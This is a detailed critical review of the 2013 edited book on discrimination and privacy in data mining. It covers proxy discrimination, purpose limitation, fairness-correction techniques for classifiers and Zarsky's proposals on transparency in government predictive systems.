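# "Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society" (2013), edited by Bart Custers, Toon Calders, Bart Schermer and Tal Zarsky

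## How the book came about, what it argues and what Zarsky did

*Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2013) is a collection of nineteen chapters on how data mining and profiling can disadvantage groups of people and intrude on their privacy, and on what engineers and lawmakers might do about it. Its editors were Bart Custers and Bart Schermer, of the law faculty at Leiden University; Toon Calders, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology; and Tal Zarsky, of the law faculty at the University of Haifa. Of the 27 authors, fourteen are computer scientists, ten are lawyers and three worked for the Dutch national police. Springer published the electronic edition on 11 August 2012 and the hardcover a day later, with a copyright date of 2013. The book has 370 pages and is the third volume in the series Studies in Applied Philosophy, Epistemology and Rational Ethics.

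### Data mining, profiling and proxies

Data mining is the automated analysis of large databases to find patterns that nobody specified in advance. In the opening chapter, *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*, Custers (2013) contrasts it with ordinary statistics. A statistician usually begins with a hypothesis and tests it, while data mining software generates hypotheses itself and can test thousands of them. Running the algorithm is the third of five steps, after collecting and preparing the data and before interpreting the output and acting on it. The most common techniques are classification, which sorts records into predefined classes; clustering, which groups similar records; and regression, which describes the data with a mathematical function.

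Profiling means ascribing characteristics to a person or group, often on the basis of such patterns. A profile that is accurate for a group can be wrong about many of its members. Custers imagines a neighborhood where 80% of people are unemployed and a local government that writes to everyone there about benefits. One letter in five goes to someone with a job. A misdirected letter does little harm, but the same reasoning can do more harm when an insurer or a lender uses it.

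Redlining is the book's standard example of how this turns into discrimination. The word comes from the practice of drawing a red line on a map around neighborhoods where a company would not invest or sell, which shut out black inner-city residents. Postcodes in a database can be used in the same way. If people in one area have poor health on average, an insurer can reject applicants by postcode without asking about their health. The postcode is then a proxy, a seemingly neutral attribute that predicts a sensitive one. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity or gender, whose use in decisions the law restricts. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule disadvantages a protected group without mentioning it. Custers notes that a company may be free to choose the areas in which it does business, so refusing applicants by postcode may be lawful even where refusing them on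 the sensitive ground would not be.

Bias can also enter before any analysis begins. If the police watch only minority neighborhoods, their records fill up with minority suspects, and anyone who searches those records for criminals will find only minority criminals. The redlining insurer's data may be perfectly accurate, but these police records are inaccurate because they leave out the offenders the police never looked for, and designing the algorithm more carefully won't fix that.

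People drew up profiles long before computers, but Custers gives four reasons for treating data mining as a separate problem. First, software tests far more hypotheses than researchers could, though he concedes that this scale makes old problems worse without necessarily creating new ones. Second, it finds relations that are not causal or that nobody understands. Third, these relations can link a trivial fact to a sensitive one. In his invented example, drivers of red cars have more colon cancer, so people who disclose the color of their car unknowingly reveal something about their health. Fourth, data entered into computer systems is rarely erased.

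### A one-year project that did not end

In 2009 the Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research (NWO) began a program on responsible innovation to bring engineers together with lawyers and ethicists while a technology was still being developed. Custers describes how engineers and users both evade responsibility, which makes such a program necessary. Engineers like to say that they only build a tool, which others can use for better or worse, and users say that they only use the tool as its designers intended.

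One of the grants went to a team that, in Custers's words, "consisted of the editors of this book". They asked how far legal and ethical rules could be built into data mining algorithms so that the resulting selection rules would not discriminate. They tested their ideas on public-security data from police and justice departments. NWO scheduled the project to run from October 2009 to October 2010. According to Custers, it never really stopped, chiefly because the team found that after they deleted gender, ethnic background and nationality from a database, the software could still produce discriminatory patterns, as the computer science chapters show.

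NWO's program had "valorization panels", in which people from industry and government discussed results with the researchers so that the work would find a use in practice. This project's panel thought the technical results would interest people without a technical background and asked for a book they could follow, so the authors avoided equations or moved them to footnotes. Two panel members also wrote for the volume, Rutger Rienks of the national police and Sunil Choenni of the justice ministry's research center, and Custers led a project on policing technology at the same ministry. Two of the three chapters on practical applications deal with police and court data, probably because of these ties.

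| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| I. Opportunities of Data Mining and Profiling | 1–3 | Introduction; the main techniques; how unbiased computation can yield discriminatory decisions |
| II. Possible Discrimination and Privacy Issues | 4–7 | Anti-discrimination and data protection law; finding discrimination in past decisions; a bibliography; the limits of data protection law |
| III. Practical Applications | 8–10 | Explainable and non-explainable discrimination; policing; judicial databases |
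| IV. Solutions in Code | 11–14 | Privacy-preserving data mining; models that discriminate less |
| V. Solutions in Law, Norms and the Market | 15–18 | Minimum datasets; a right to oblivion; transparency; data mining as a search |
| VI. Concise Conclusions | 19 | The editors' joint argument |

The division between Parts IV and V comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who distinguished four things that regulate behavior: law, social norms, the market and the architecture of technology, or "code". Norms can keep people from smoking without asking even where it is legal, high prices limit what people buy, and a photocopier can be designed to refuse to copy banknotes, without police enforcement. Custers gave code its own part because so many constraints can be built into data mining software. He put law, norms and the market together in Part V, adding that technology was not the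 only kind of solution.

The title pages and introduction show that Zarsky belonged to the project team and was one of the four editors, with Custers as lead editor. He wrote chapter 17, on transparency in data mining, and chapter 18, on whether to treat data mining as a search in the legal sense. He also co-wrote chapter 19, where he is listed third of four co-authors. He had already written his doctoral dissertation at Columbia Law School on privacy and data mining. Neither the introduction nor the front matter records how the editors divided their work, and chapter 19 does not attribute passages to individuals, so its argument should be attributed to all four co-authors.

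### Three safeguards that the editors gave up on

In the final chapter, *The way forward*, Custers, Calders and colleagues (2013) observe that privacy law and anti-discrimination law have different sources, but people who worry about either privacy or discrimination usually get the same advice, which is to keep their data to themselves. The editors examine the three legal and technical forms of that advice: access controls, anonymity and purpose specification. All three act before anyone uses the data, and the editors think data mining defeats them.

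Access controls rest on the idea that privacy is a person's control over who learns what. Custers and colleagues point out that organizations now get most personal data indirectly, by buying, sharing or linking datasets, so people often do not know who holds information about them and cannot control it. They also cannot call information back once it has spread. To support this, the editors cite information theory, writing that the dissemination of information was shown in 1948 to follow "the rules of entropy", and that entropy goes only one way. The formula in their footnote, H(X) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ), does not show this. It measures how uncertain someone is about the value of a data item X, given the probability p of each possible value. It has no term for copies or the number of people who hold them, and no rule that entropy must increase. The practical point holds without the formula,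 because a deleted record survives wherever somebody has copied it.

The editors' most original objection to access controls is that data mining can fill in what people leave blank. An algorithm trained on people who disclosed an attribute can predict it for those who did not, so withholding it protects them very little. The editors say this is easy if few data are missing compared with the rest, though that depends a good deal on the attribute. The objection holds even if the predictions are inaccurate, because a wrong guess about someone's health can lose them an insurance policy just as a right one can.

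Anonymity also fails, because profiles built from anonymous records can be applied to identifiable people. European law restricted the processing of personal data but not anonymous data, so companies had good reason to mine anonymous records and build group profiles from them. If a profile links white cars with careful driving, an insurer that applies it to John, who drives a white car, creates new personal data about him that he never supplied and may never hear of. Hiding sensitive attributes from decision-makers has the same problem, since a name often reveals gender or ethnicity, and an occupation or postcode may too. The editors still see value in anonymity where nobody is mining data or profiling people.

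Purpose specification is the data protection principle that an organization must state why it collects data and limit later use to that purpose. Custers and colleagues give three reasons why the principle was losing its meaning. Organizations that want as much data as possible write purposes so broad that they exclude nothing, such as "to better understand your needs". Purposes also change. The organization then amends its privacy statement but keeps the old data, and users whose friends and files are all on the service accept the new terms because leaving is unattractive. Finally, the editors argue that data mining looks for patterns nobody knew about, so specifying a purpose beforehand is "basically impossible".

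### Whether a purpose can come before the patterns

The third reason rests on a confusion between an analyst's purpose and what the analyst will find. A bank that mines card payments to detect fraud has a purpose before it finds any patterns. It mines the data to learn whether fraudulent payments cluster late at night, in small sums or with certain merchants. The European directive of 1995 required "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes, and a company can meet that requirement without predicting its results.

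Custers's introduction supports this reading. He describes analysts who select data to answer "the questions set forth", and he calls a pattern useful only if it serves the user's goals. He also mentions theory-driven data mining, which tests a hypothesis someone already holds, whereas chapter 19 describes data mining as starting without one. A typical fraud detector uses classification. People label past payments as honest or fraudulent and the software learns to tell them apart, so the labels already reflect the purpose.

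The editors are partly right. A retailer that stores everything and mines it for whatever turns up has no purpose to state. The editors foresee that such a company might say it will use the data "for data mining purposes", and they rightly find this useless, because it names a technique and leaves the consequences open. Even the bank's customers, who know about the fraud detection, cannot foresee that shopping at two in the morning will get a card blocked. The editors tie purpose specification closely to informed consent, and this unpredictability is a serious objection to consent. It is a weaker objection to purpose specification itself, which the directive required whether or not the organization relied on consent.

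European regulators took up the question less than eight months after the book appeared, in *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, issued the opinion in preparation for a reform of the directive, not in response to the book. The authorities accepted much of the editors' description, acknowledging that member states applied the principle unevenly, that purposes were sometimes very broad, and that full anonymization was getting harder to achieve. But they drew the opposite conclusion, writing that weakening the principle because data processing had changed would be among the "most dangerous pitfalls".

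The Article 29 Working Party's opinion addresses nearly all of the editors' points. Organizations must decide their purposes by the time they collect the data. The editors cite the phrases "improving users' experience" and "future research" as signs of the principle's decay, but the Working Party considers such phrases usually too vague and therefore in breach of it. An organization that states its purpose badly still can't use the data however it likes, because the authorities will work out the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect. An organization may sometimes change its purpose, depending on how close the new purpose is to the old one, the context and people's expectations, the sensitivity of the data, the likely effects, and the safeguards. The Working Party's press release of 8 April 2013 called the principle an "important cornerstone" and also allowed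 some additional use within "carefully balanced limits".

The authorities distinguished between two uses of large-scale data analysis, which chapter 19 does not do. An organization that wants to detect general trends should keep the research strictly apart from any decision about the people in the data. If it wants to predict the behavior of particular customers and act on the prediction, it would almost always need their opt-in consent for further use of their data. The authorities make a partial exception for fraud in a footnote, where they accept that tracking and profiling may sometimes be permissible to prevent it, subject to transparency and additional safeguards.

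The opinion also casts some doubt on the fraud example. In one of its worked cases, a bank tells its clients that it will use their data to "prevent fraud and abuse of the financial system", and the authorities find this too general to be a useful specification. The words "detecting fraud" would probably not have satisfied them either. A bank could be more specific before it ran any algorithm, by saying which service and records it means and what happens to a client whose payments look suspicious.

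The two sides also disliked the European Commission's draft regulation of January 2012 for different reasons. Custers and colleagues doubted that it would repair any of the three failures, since it largely kept the existing system. The Article 29 Working Party feared that it would erode purpose limitation, because one clause let organizations process data for an incompatible purpose if they could find a new legal ground. It asked legislators to delete the clause. The exchange did not change the position of at least two of the editors. Custers and Schermer (2014), in *Responsibly Innovating Data Mining and Profiling Tools*, repeated that all three safeguards were increasingly failing and presented this as one of the main results of their project. It had also been a premise of the project, which, according to Custers's introduction, concentrated from the outset on responsibility and transparency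 after the fact and left access limits aside.

### Accountability after the fact

The editors would focus more on how organizations use data and less on who may hold it. For this they borrow ideas of liability and redress from tort law, and they mention the law on searches as another option. They also want software that detects discrimination in past decisions and methods that produce less discriminatory models. Transparency would let the public see what organizations do with data and bring discriminatory practices into political debate.

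Custers and colleagues see advantages in automated decisions. An official's prejudice can be hard to prove, they reason, whereas an auditor can review a computer's decisions in bulk, and the computer does not react to an accent or a skin color. They even consider whether elites may oppose automation because human discretion has always favored them, though they admit that this is probably paranoid. They worry more that data mining could create new disadvantaged groups, made up of people scattered through society who share an attribute that counts against them in an algorithm. These people would have no political force and might not know that they formed a group at all. This is a strong argument for transparency, because people cannot seek redress for treatment they know nothing about.

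It is a poor argument for dropping purpose specification. Holding an organization to account for how it uses data requires a standard to judge that use against, and a purpose written down in advance is the most obvious one. Largely for this reason, the Article 29 Working Party called purpose specification "a necessary condition for accountability". It also wanted companies to show people their profiles and disclose the criteria behind decisions, and noted that inferences are often more sensitive than the data. The Working Party therefore wanted much of the transparency that the editors wanted, but in addition to purpose specification.

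The editors compared detecting discrimination to filtering spam, where each improvement in the filter prompts a new evasion, and wrote that no method in the book could guarantee a model that would survive a trial in court. Audits can also conflict with privacy. To find out whether a harmless-looking criterion stands in for ethnicity, an auditor may need to know the ethnicity of the people in the database, which privacy advice tells people to withhold. Custers and colleagues acknowledged this conflict and left it for further thought.

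## The computer science chapters: why deleting sensitive data fails and how models can be corrected

The editors' project found that deleting gender and ethnicity from the data does not stop a model from discriminating. Calders and Žliobaitė (2013) explain why in *Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures*. They imagine a company that has no wish to discriminate and wants only accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. Its software learns from training data (records of past cases with known outcomes). This works if future cases resemble the records and the records represent the population. Calders and Žliobaitė use invented examples to describe three situations in which one of these conditions fails.

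### How a neutral procedure goes wrong

Sometimes the recorded outcomes reflect prejudice. An employment bureau might train a model on past placements to suggest jobs to applicants. If companies used to keep women off their boards, the model will suggest board positions to men. Prejudice can distort an outcome in this way only if the outcome was somebody's judgment, such as whether a candidate was suitable, rather than a matter of fact, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Outcomes can also go out of date. According to figures Calders and Žliobaitė cite, women earned 59 cents for every dollar men earned in 1979, and 81 cents in 2009. A bank that uses old records to guess which customers are wealthy will underestimate women's wealth, and correcting the model would make it fairer and more accurate.

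In other cases the outcomes are correct but the sample is skewed. Police officers check young drivers for alcohol routinely, but check drivers over 40 only when they strongly suspect drinking. An unusually high share of the women over 40 in their records were therefore drunk, and a model trained on those records could rate middle-aged women as especially dangerous drivers. The skew here hurts a group that the police rarely checked, whereas in Custers's example of biased police records it hurt the group they watched.

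The third problem is missing information. An insurer cannot observe how its customers drive, so its software uses age, gender and horsepower instead. Calders and Žliobaitė give a table of eight customers in which all three high-risk drivers drive aggressively. Two of the three are men, so gender becomes a proxy for driving style. As a result, a calm man pays more than an aggressive woman of the same age with the same car.

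Deleting the sensitive attribute does not help if a proxy remains. In another of their tables, a bank has approved four European applicants, whose postcodes all begin with 12, and refused four Asian applicants, whose postcodes all begin with 10. A model trained without ethnicity can use postcode to reach the same decisions. The bank could delete the postcode too, but it would lose information about house prices, which it has a good reason to use. Training separate models for each group doesn't work either. If a university has in practice demanded a test score of about 80 from women and 70 from men, each model will reproduce its own group's threshold. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022), Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra later used causal terms to separate the direct effect of a protected attribute on decisions from "induced" discrimination, a change in the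 influence of other features associated with that attribute.

Verwer and Calders (2013), in *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models*, show how little deletion achieves on real data. They used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records, to predict who has a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. They set their model to predict as many high earners as there were in the data, and the gap in its predictions grew to 23 points. When they removed gender from the data, the gap was still 21 points. The model that used gender also missed 54% of the women who had high incomes, compared with 32% of the men. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, describes deleting sensitive data, or "fairness through unawareness", as still the dominant paradigm.

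### Searching past decisions

Before anyone can correct discrimination, they have to find it. A bank may treat women and men alike overall and still refuse most foreign women who want to buy a car, and nobody can check every such combination by hand. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2013), in *The Discovery of Discrimination*, use data mining for the search. Their software extracts rules of the form "if a person belongs to group A in context B, then refuse", and keeps those that cover some minimum number of people. Each rule has a confidence, the share of people fitting its conditions whom the bank refused. The main measure, extended lift, compares this with the confidence of the same rule without the group:

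extended lift = confidence(A and B → refuse) / confidence(B → refuse)

If a lender gives bad credit ratings to 75% of black applicants in New York and 25% of all applicants there, the extended lift is 3. An analyst chooses a threshold, ideally one taken from law, and examines every rule above it.

Pedreschi and colleagues tried this on 1,000 records of German bank customers. Among applicants for a loan to buy a new car, they report that 17.5% overall and 27.7% of female foreign workers were refused, an extended lift of 1.58. The second figure is 13 people out of 47. If all 47 had faced the average risk, 13 or more would still be refused by chance about 6% of the time, and a search through thousands of rules will turn up many such coincidences. The researchers had developed significance tests in earlier papers but do not apply one to this rule here. The records also classify customers as good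 or bad creditors, and the researchers read "bad" as a refusal. If the label instead reflects missed payments, the pattern cannot show whether the bank was prejudiced.

The method can also infer discrimination when the data do not record ethnicity. In an invented case, a Liverpool furniture store rejects 99% of job applicants from one postcode, against 9% across the city, and census data show that 80% of the people in that postcode are black. Even if every successful applicant from the postcode is black, the store accepts only 1.25% of the black applicants from there (0.01/0.8). It therefore rejects at least 98.75% of them, nearly eleven times the city average. This assumes that the applicants have the same ethnic mix as the residents.

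The same refusal rates can look more or less discriminatory depending on the measure. Let p₁ be the share of the protected group that a bank refuses and p₂ the share of everyone else that it refuses. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, British law refers to the difference p₁ − p₂, the EU Court of Justice has emphasized the ratio p₁/p₂, and American courts mainly use the ratio of acceptance rates, (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). In the United States, a ratio below four fifths generally counts as evidence of discrimination. This rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, although Pedreschi and colleagues attribute it to the Equal Pay Act. If a bank refuses 2% of women and 1% of men, women are twice as likely to be refused, but their acceptance rate is about 99% of the men's. If it refuses 90% of women and 80% of men, women are only 1.125 times as likely to be refused, but half as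 likely to get a loan.

An accused employer can reply that a suspicious rule only reflects a legitimate one. For example, it may have rejected women because few of them could drive a truck, which the job required. Pedreschi and colleagues turn this defense into a test. Nearly everyone in the group must fall under the neutral rule, and that rule must lead to rejection at least as often as the suspicious one. Most of the suspicious rules in the German data passed, and they conclude that solid evidence of discrimination is very hard to find. This conclusion is too generous to the bank, because the test shows only that some neutral rule fits the data. A rule about postcodes could fit just as well, and somebody still has to judge whether the rule is a good reason for refusing people.

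### How much of a gap is discrimination

The same problem arises with whole groups. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. But women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into, and within departments there was a small bias in favor of women. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, propose splitting such a gap into two parts. They calculate how large the gap would be if each program admitted men and women at the same rate. They treat that part as explained by the choice of program and the rest as illegal discrimination.

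Take an invented university with two programs:

| Program | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted | Common rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 80% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medicine | 20% | 80% | 25% | 15% | 20% |

The university admits 53% of men (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 25) and 24% of women (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 15), a gap of 29 points. If each program admitted everyone at a common rate, the average of its rates for men and women, the university would admit 52% of men and 28% of women. The choice of program therefore explains 24 points of the gap, and 5 remain unexplained.

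The arithmetic is sound, and there is a quick way to check it. For each program, multiply the difference between the men's and women's admission rates by the average of the two shares applying. Computing contributes nothing, and medicine contributes 10 points × 50%, which is 5. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the same decomposition in 1955. (The chapter's own example contains a misprint, 22 − 10 = 10, where the authors mean 22 − 12.)

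The choice of common rate is harder to settle. A footnote in the chapter mentions weighting by the number of applicants, but the formula in the underlying paper, *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011), takes the plain average. They assume that a prejudiced committee adds a fixed bonus to each man's score and subtracts the same amount from each woman's, so the fair rate lies about halfway between the men's and women's rates. The alternative is to keep the number of students in each program unchanged. If equal numbers of men and women applied, medicine's common rate would then be 17%, and the gap would split into 25.8 explained points and 3.2 unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues object that this penalizes medicine for having mostly female applicants, because prejudice against them has already lowered its intake. But they concede that their average suits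 loans better and that a fixed number may be more reasonable for university admissions, where places are limited, so by their own account 3.2 may be the better figure for a university.

The method also requires someone to decide what counts as an explanation, and the authors leave that to lawmakers and experts in the field. In the Adult data, the attribute "relationship" explains much of the income gap, but its values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal gender. Working hours are a more plausible explanation, and the authors warn that ignoring them would discriminate against men. Yet the men in the data worked only about 16% more hours than the women and earned nearly three times as much, so hours alone can hardly account for most of the difference. The authors also assume that the programs' past admission rates were not themselves a hidden form of discrimination. If the university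 had kept medicine small because women wanted to study it, their formula would count the resulting gap in admissions as explained.

### Correcting the data, the training or the model

Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, try to remove the whole gap between the shares of men and women who receive the favorable prediction, regardless of what might explain it. Their methods change the training data, the learning procedure or the finished model. Later researchers kept this classification, for example in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022).

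One way to correct the data is "massaging", which changes recorded outcomes. An ordinary model first ranks everyone by their chance of a favorable outcome. The analyst then changes the outcomes of the highest-ranked women without a favorable outcome and the lowest-ranked men with one, on the theory that prejudice matters most in close cases. In an example with ten people, four of the five men and two of the five women have high incomes. Changing one woman's label to high and one man's to low leaves three men and three women with high incomes, and the gap falls from 40 percentage points to zero.

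The correction in this example also widens the gap between natives and non-natives. The man who loses his favorable label is the only non-native who had one, and the woman who gains one is a native. Before the correction, five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives had the favorable label. Afterwards, all of the natives and none of the non-natives have it. Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that removing one kind of discrimination may introduce another, but they do not point out that their own table illustrates this.

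"Reweighing" keeps the labels unchanged but gives some records more weight than others. Half the people in the example are women and 60% have high incomes, so if the two were unrelated, 30% of the records would be women with high incomes. Only 20% are, so each of these women gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. Men with high incomes get a weight of 0.75. If the software cannot handle weights, analysts can instead draw a new sample in which records with higher weights are more likely to appear.

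One method changes how the software builds a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether they have a degree, until each person reaches a "leaf" that holds a prediction. The software normally picks the questions that best separate high earners from low earners. The adapted version looks for questions that do this without also separating men from women. To correct a finished tree, an analyst reverses the predictions at certain leaves, starting with those that most reduce the gap between men and women for each point of accuracy lost.

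The authors tested these methods on the full Adult dataset of 48,842 people, where the gap was 19.45 points. An ordinary tree that did not use gender when making predictions had a gap of 16.65 points and was 86.01% accurate. Trees trained on corrected data had a gap of 3.32 points and were 84.44% accurate. Reversing leaves eliminated the gap with what the authors call reasonably high accuracy. Changing the questions did little by itself, which surprised them. Guessing that nobody had a high income would be right 76% of the time. The ordinary tree improves on that by ten points, and correcting the data loses 1.6 points, about a sixth of the improvement.

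Corrected data work with any learning software but do not guarantee that the resulting model will be free of discrimination. Analysts can correct a finished model until the gap disappears in test data, but each type of model needs its own method. Kamiran and Žliobaitė also tried massaging and resampling separately within each value of an explanatory attribute, to remove only the unexplained part of the gap. This worked well on the Adult data, with one exception, and less well on Dutch census records of 60,420 people.

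Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination Prevention Methods*, start from the rules found by Pedreschi and colleagues' search and edit records until no rule exceeds the threshold. They adapted the idea from privacy research on hiding patterns in data. In the German credit records, they found 991 discriminatory rules at a threshold of 1.2 and 30 at 1.7, and removed all of them. The version of their method that usually distorted the data least changes approvals of men into refusals, which lowers women's relative disadvantage without helping any woman. They checked the edited data for discriminatory rules, which is a weaker test than checking a model's decisions about new people.

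Verwer and Calders offer three corrections for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each attribute as separate evidence for or against an outcome and compare the total with a threshold. The simplest is to set a lower threshold for women. Another is to train separate models for men and women and adjust both thresholds, since separate models alone would repeat past decisions. The third adds a hidden variable for the decision each person would have received without discrimination. The expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between estimating these hidden decisions and refitting the model to them. Kamiran and colleagues report that their methods were more accurate than a Bayesian model of this kind for a given gap between groups.

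Verwer and Calders call all three positive discrimination and warn that several countries prohibit it. Separate thresholds also violate Calders and Žliobaitė's initial definition, under which a model discriminates if it treats two people differently who differ only in gender. Žliobaitė later argued in the University of Helsinki's *Algorithms can be biased if trained on biased data* that developers need sensitive data to build a fair algorithm, but that the finished algorithm should not use them to make decisions, which would rule out separate thresholds. But a model that does not use gender can close the gap only through proxies, for example by favoring occupations in which most workers are women. This also benefits the men in those occupations, and it doesn't help women who work in others.

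### The price of equal rates

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the gap really exists. A model that predicted everyone's income correctly in the Adult data would reproduce the gap of 19.45 points exactly, and so would be discriminatory by Kamiran and colleagues' measure. To bring the gap to zero, it would have to mislabel at least 3,149 people, more than 6% of the total, and these would be real errors because incomes are facts. But if past managers rejected good candidates because they were women, a corrected hiring model will look less accurate when an analyst compares its choices with theirs, even if it chooses better people.

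Equal rates are also only one idea of fairness, and several reasonable ones conflict. If an outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for the two groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have since proved a version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), as has Alexandra Chouldechova in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

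For example, suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would repay a loan, and a lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, regardless of gender. It approves 50 men, of whom 40 repay, and 38 women, of whom 24 repay. Its error rates are the same for men and women, but 80% of the approved men repay and only 63% of the approved women do. To raise the women's figure to 80% without turning away more women who would repay, the lender could approve only 6 of the 70 women who would default, or 9%, while still approving 20% of the men who would default. The original approval rates, 50% for men and 38% for women, are also unequal, so the lender would fail Kamiran and colleagues' test too.

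Hinsch argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion and treats distributive justice as a separate question. That would avoid the conflict only if legislators and courts agreed on the criterion, but Pedreschi and colleagues had already found them using different ones. The proofs are another reason for the editors' doubts about how a corrected model would fare at trial, since a model that satisfies one court's measure may fail another's.

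## The legal chapters: data protection law, and Zarsky on transparency and searches

The computer scientists showed that deleting data does not prevent discrimination. The lawyers in the book disagree about whether the law should still try to limit data. In *Risks of Profiling and the Limits of Data Protection Law*, Schermer (2013) doubts that the European rules can control profiling. One of his concerns is "de-individualisation", or judging people by the characteristics of a group, as in Custers's example of the letters about benefits. Schermer wants closer legal scrutiny of what organizations are trying to achieve with data, and wants engineers to build ethical limits into their systems.

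Van der Sloot (2013), in *From Data Minimization to Data Minimummization*, objects to data minimization, the principle that nobody should collect more personal data than the purpose needs. He argues that stripped-down data lose their context and people then misread them. For example, a record of an unpaid bill is misleading if it omits that the customer was disputing the charge. He proposes a mandatory minimum dataset, which would require anyone who uses data to keep enough to preserve their meaning.

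Finocchiaro and Ricci (2013), in *Quality of Information, the Right to Oblivion and Digital Reputation*, argue for a right to have old information deleted. They describe a dispute in which Spain's data protection agency ordered Google to remove links to certain pages. One of the people concerned was a plastic surgeon who wanted newspaper articles about a 1991 malpractice case removed from the search results. Van der Sloot would complete such a record rather than delete it. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because an old accusation without its outcome is also out of context.

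Gellert, de Vries and colleagues (2013) find in *A Comparative Analysis of Anti-Discrimination and Data Protection Legislations* that both kinds of law increasingly work in the same way, through administrative bodies and individual rights. The two also overlap, as in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. Germany kept no such register of its own citizens, and the EU Court of Justice ruled that using the register to fight crime discriminated against citizens of other EU countries.

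### What a government should disclose

Zarsky's two chapters are about governments that use data mining to predict who will evade tax, commit a crime or attack an aircraft. He leaves companies aside because a government can collect data without consent and take away a person's property, liberty or life. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials planned a project called Total Information Awareness, which would have searched public and personal records for signs of terrorism. Congress stopped it, and Zarsky thinks its secrecy contributed to the hostility toward it. He also writes that the Department of Homeland Security was already mining data to screen travelers, but in a December 2010 report that he cites in a footnote, the department said it had not yet begun.

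Critics of such projects often demand transparency without specifying what they want to see. Zarsky (2013), in *Transparency in Data Mining*, therefore divides prediction into four segments and asks what the government should disclose in each. Publishing an algorithm would reveal only part of the process, because analysts make important choices throughout, such as which databases to combine, what counts as a suspicious event and which odd results to throw out.

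| Segment | What happens | What Zarsky recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Analysts choose datasets and match the records in them | Publish the list of datasets; leave the matching to internal auditors and selected experts |
| Analysis | Software looks for patterns, within error rates that officials accept | Show the code to selected experts; publish the accepted error rates |
| Use | The government applies the model to people | Keep the predictive factors secret; require interpretable models; do not require a causal theory |
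| Feedback | Officials compare predictions with results | Study errors, overall success and effects on minorities, and publish the findings |

Zarsky considers whether four reasons for transparency apply to each segment. The first is shame: officials may behave better if the public can see what they do. This works only if the public takes an interest, the officials care about their reputations and the conduct breaks a norm that people already hold. A junior analyst who matches records carelessly, for example, may have changed jobs before anyone notices. Another reason, which he calls crowdsourcing, is that outside experts can find mistakes the government has missed.

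The other two reasons concern autonomy. People should have some control over their personal data, and these systems use data about nearly everyone, so nearly everyone could claim a right to be told about them. But Zarsky thinks this claim weakens as the analysis moves further from the original data, and he concedes that European law takes a different view. People harmed by a prediction have a stronger claim to know why. They are a small part of the population but are likely to post what they learn online. Zarsky concludes that the government should give everyone a full account, because otherwise the public will piece together a distorted one.

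**Collection.** Anyone can understand a list of datasets, and a bad choice of datasets could embarrass the officials who made it. Few people would follow how analysts match records, so Zarsky would keep those details from the public. Yet he cites research that describes matching as a "major contributor to inaccuracies in data mining". If an agency confuses two people with the same name, the mistake can ruin every later step, and those people could often correct it. He also points out that agencies may have no written rules for matching and would then have to write some first.

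**Analysis.** The experts who saw the code could not share it commercially, but they could tell the public if they found a hidden agenda in it. Accepted error rates should be public because they express a political choice between catching more offenders and troubling fewer innocent people. Zarsky equates these rates with "support", the share of records that a rule covers, and "confidence", which Pedreschi and colleagues also used, but neither measures how many offenders the rule misses.

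A single published figure could also mislead. Suppose a system screens a million travelers, 100 of whom are dangerous. It flags 99 of the dangerous travelers and 1% of the others. The agency could truthfully announce an error rate of 1%, but 9,999 of the 10,098 flagged travelers, or about 99%, would be harmless. A law that required agencies to publish error rates would have to specify which ones.

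**Use.** Zarsky says the people affected have their strongest claim to transparency here, because the factors in the model explain why it singled them out. He still accepts secrecy, since people who knew the factors could evade the system, and he thinks a demand to publish them "has no chance". Instead he would require every model to be interpretable, meaning somebody can state the reasons for its decisions in human language. Analysts could then discard ridiculous correlations, and officials would avoid them for fear of a leak. Zarsky notes that simpler models tend to be less accurate, and he would accept some loss of efficiency.

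Zarsky would not require a theory of why a factor predicts an offense. He thinks people can come up with a cause for almost any correlation, so the requirement would be a weak check. For example, it is easy to imagine why a terrorist might pay cash for a one-way ticket, but the explanation may not be true. The requirement would also slow the work down and increase the stigma on anyone who fits the pattern.

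This compromise gives a traveler very little. She knows that somebody could explain why the system flagged her, but nobody has to tell her, so she cannot point out a mistake. The argument that transparency helps people evade detection applies only to factors they can change. A smuggler who hears that cash attracts attention can pay by card, but he cannot change his age. Zarsky leaves the arguments against transparency to future work, so he never properly weighs them against the traveler's interest, even though his case for secrecy depends on them.

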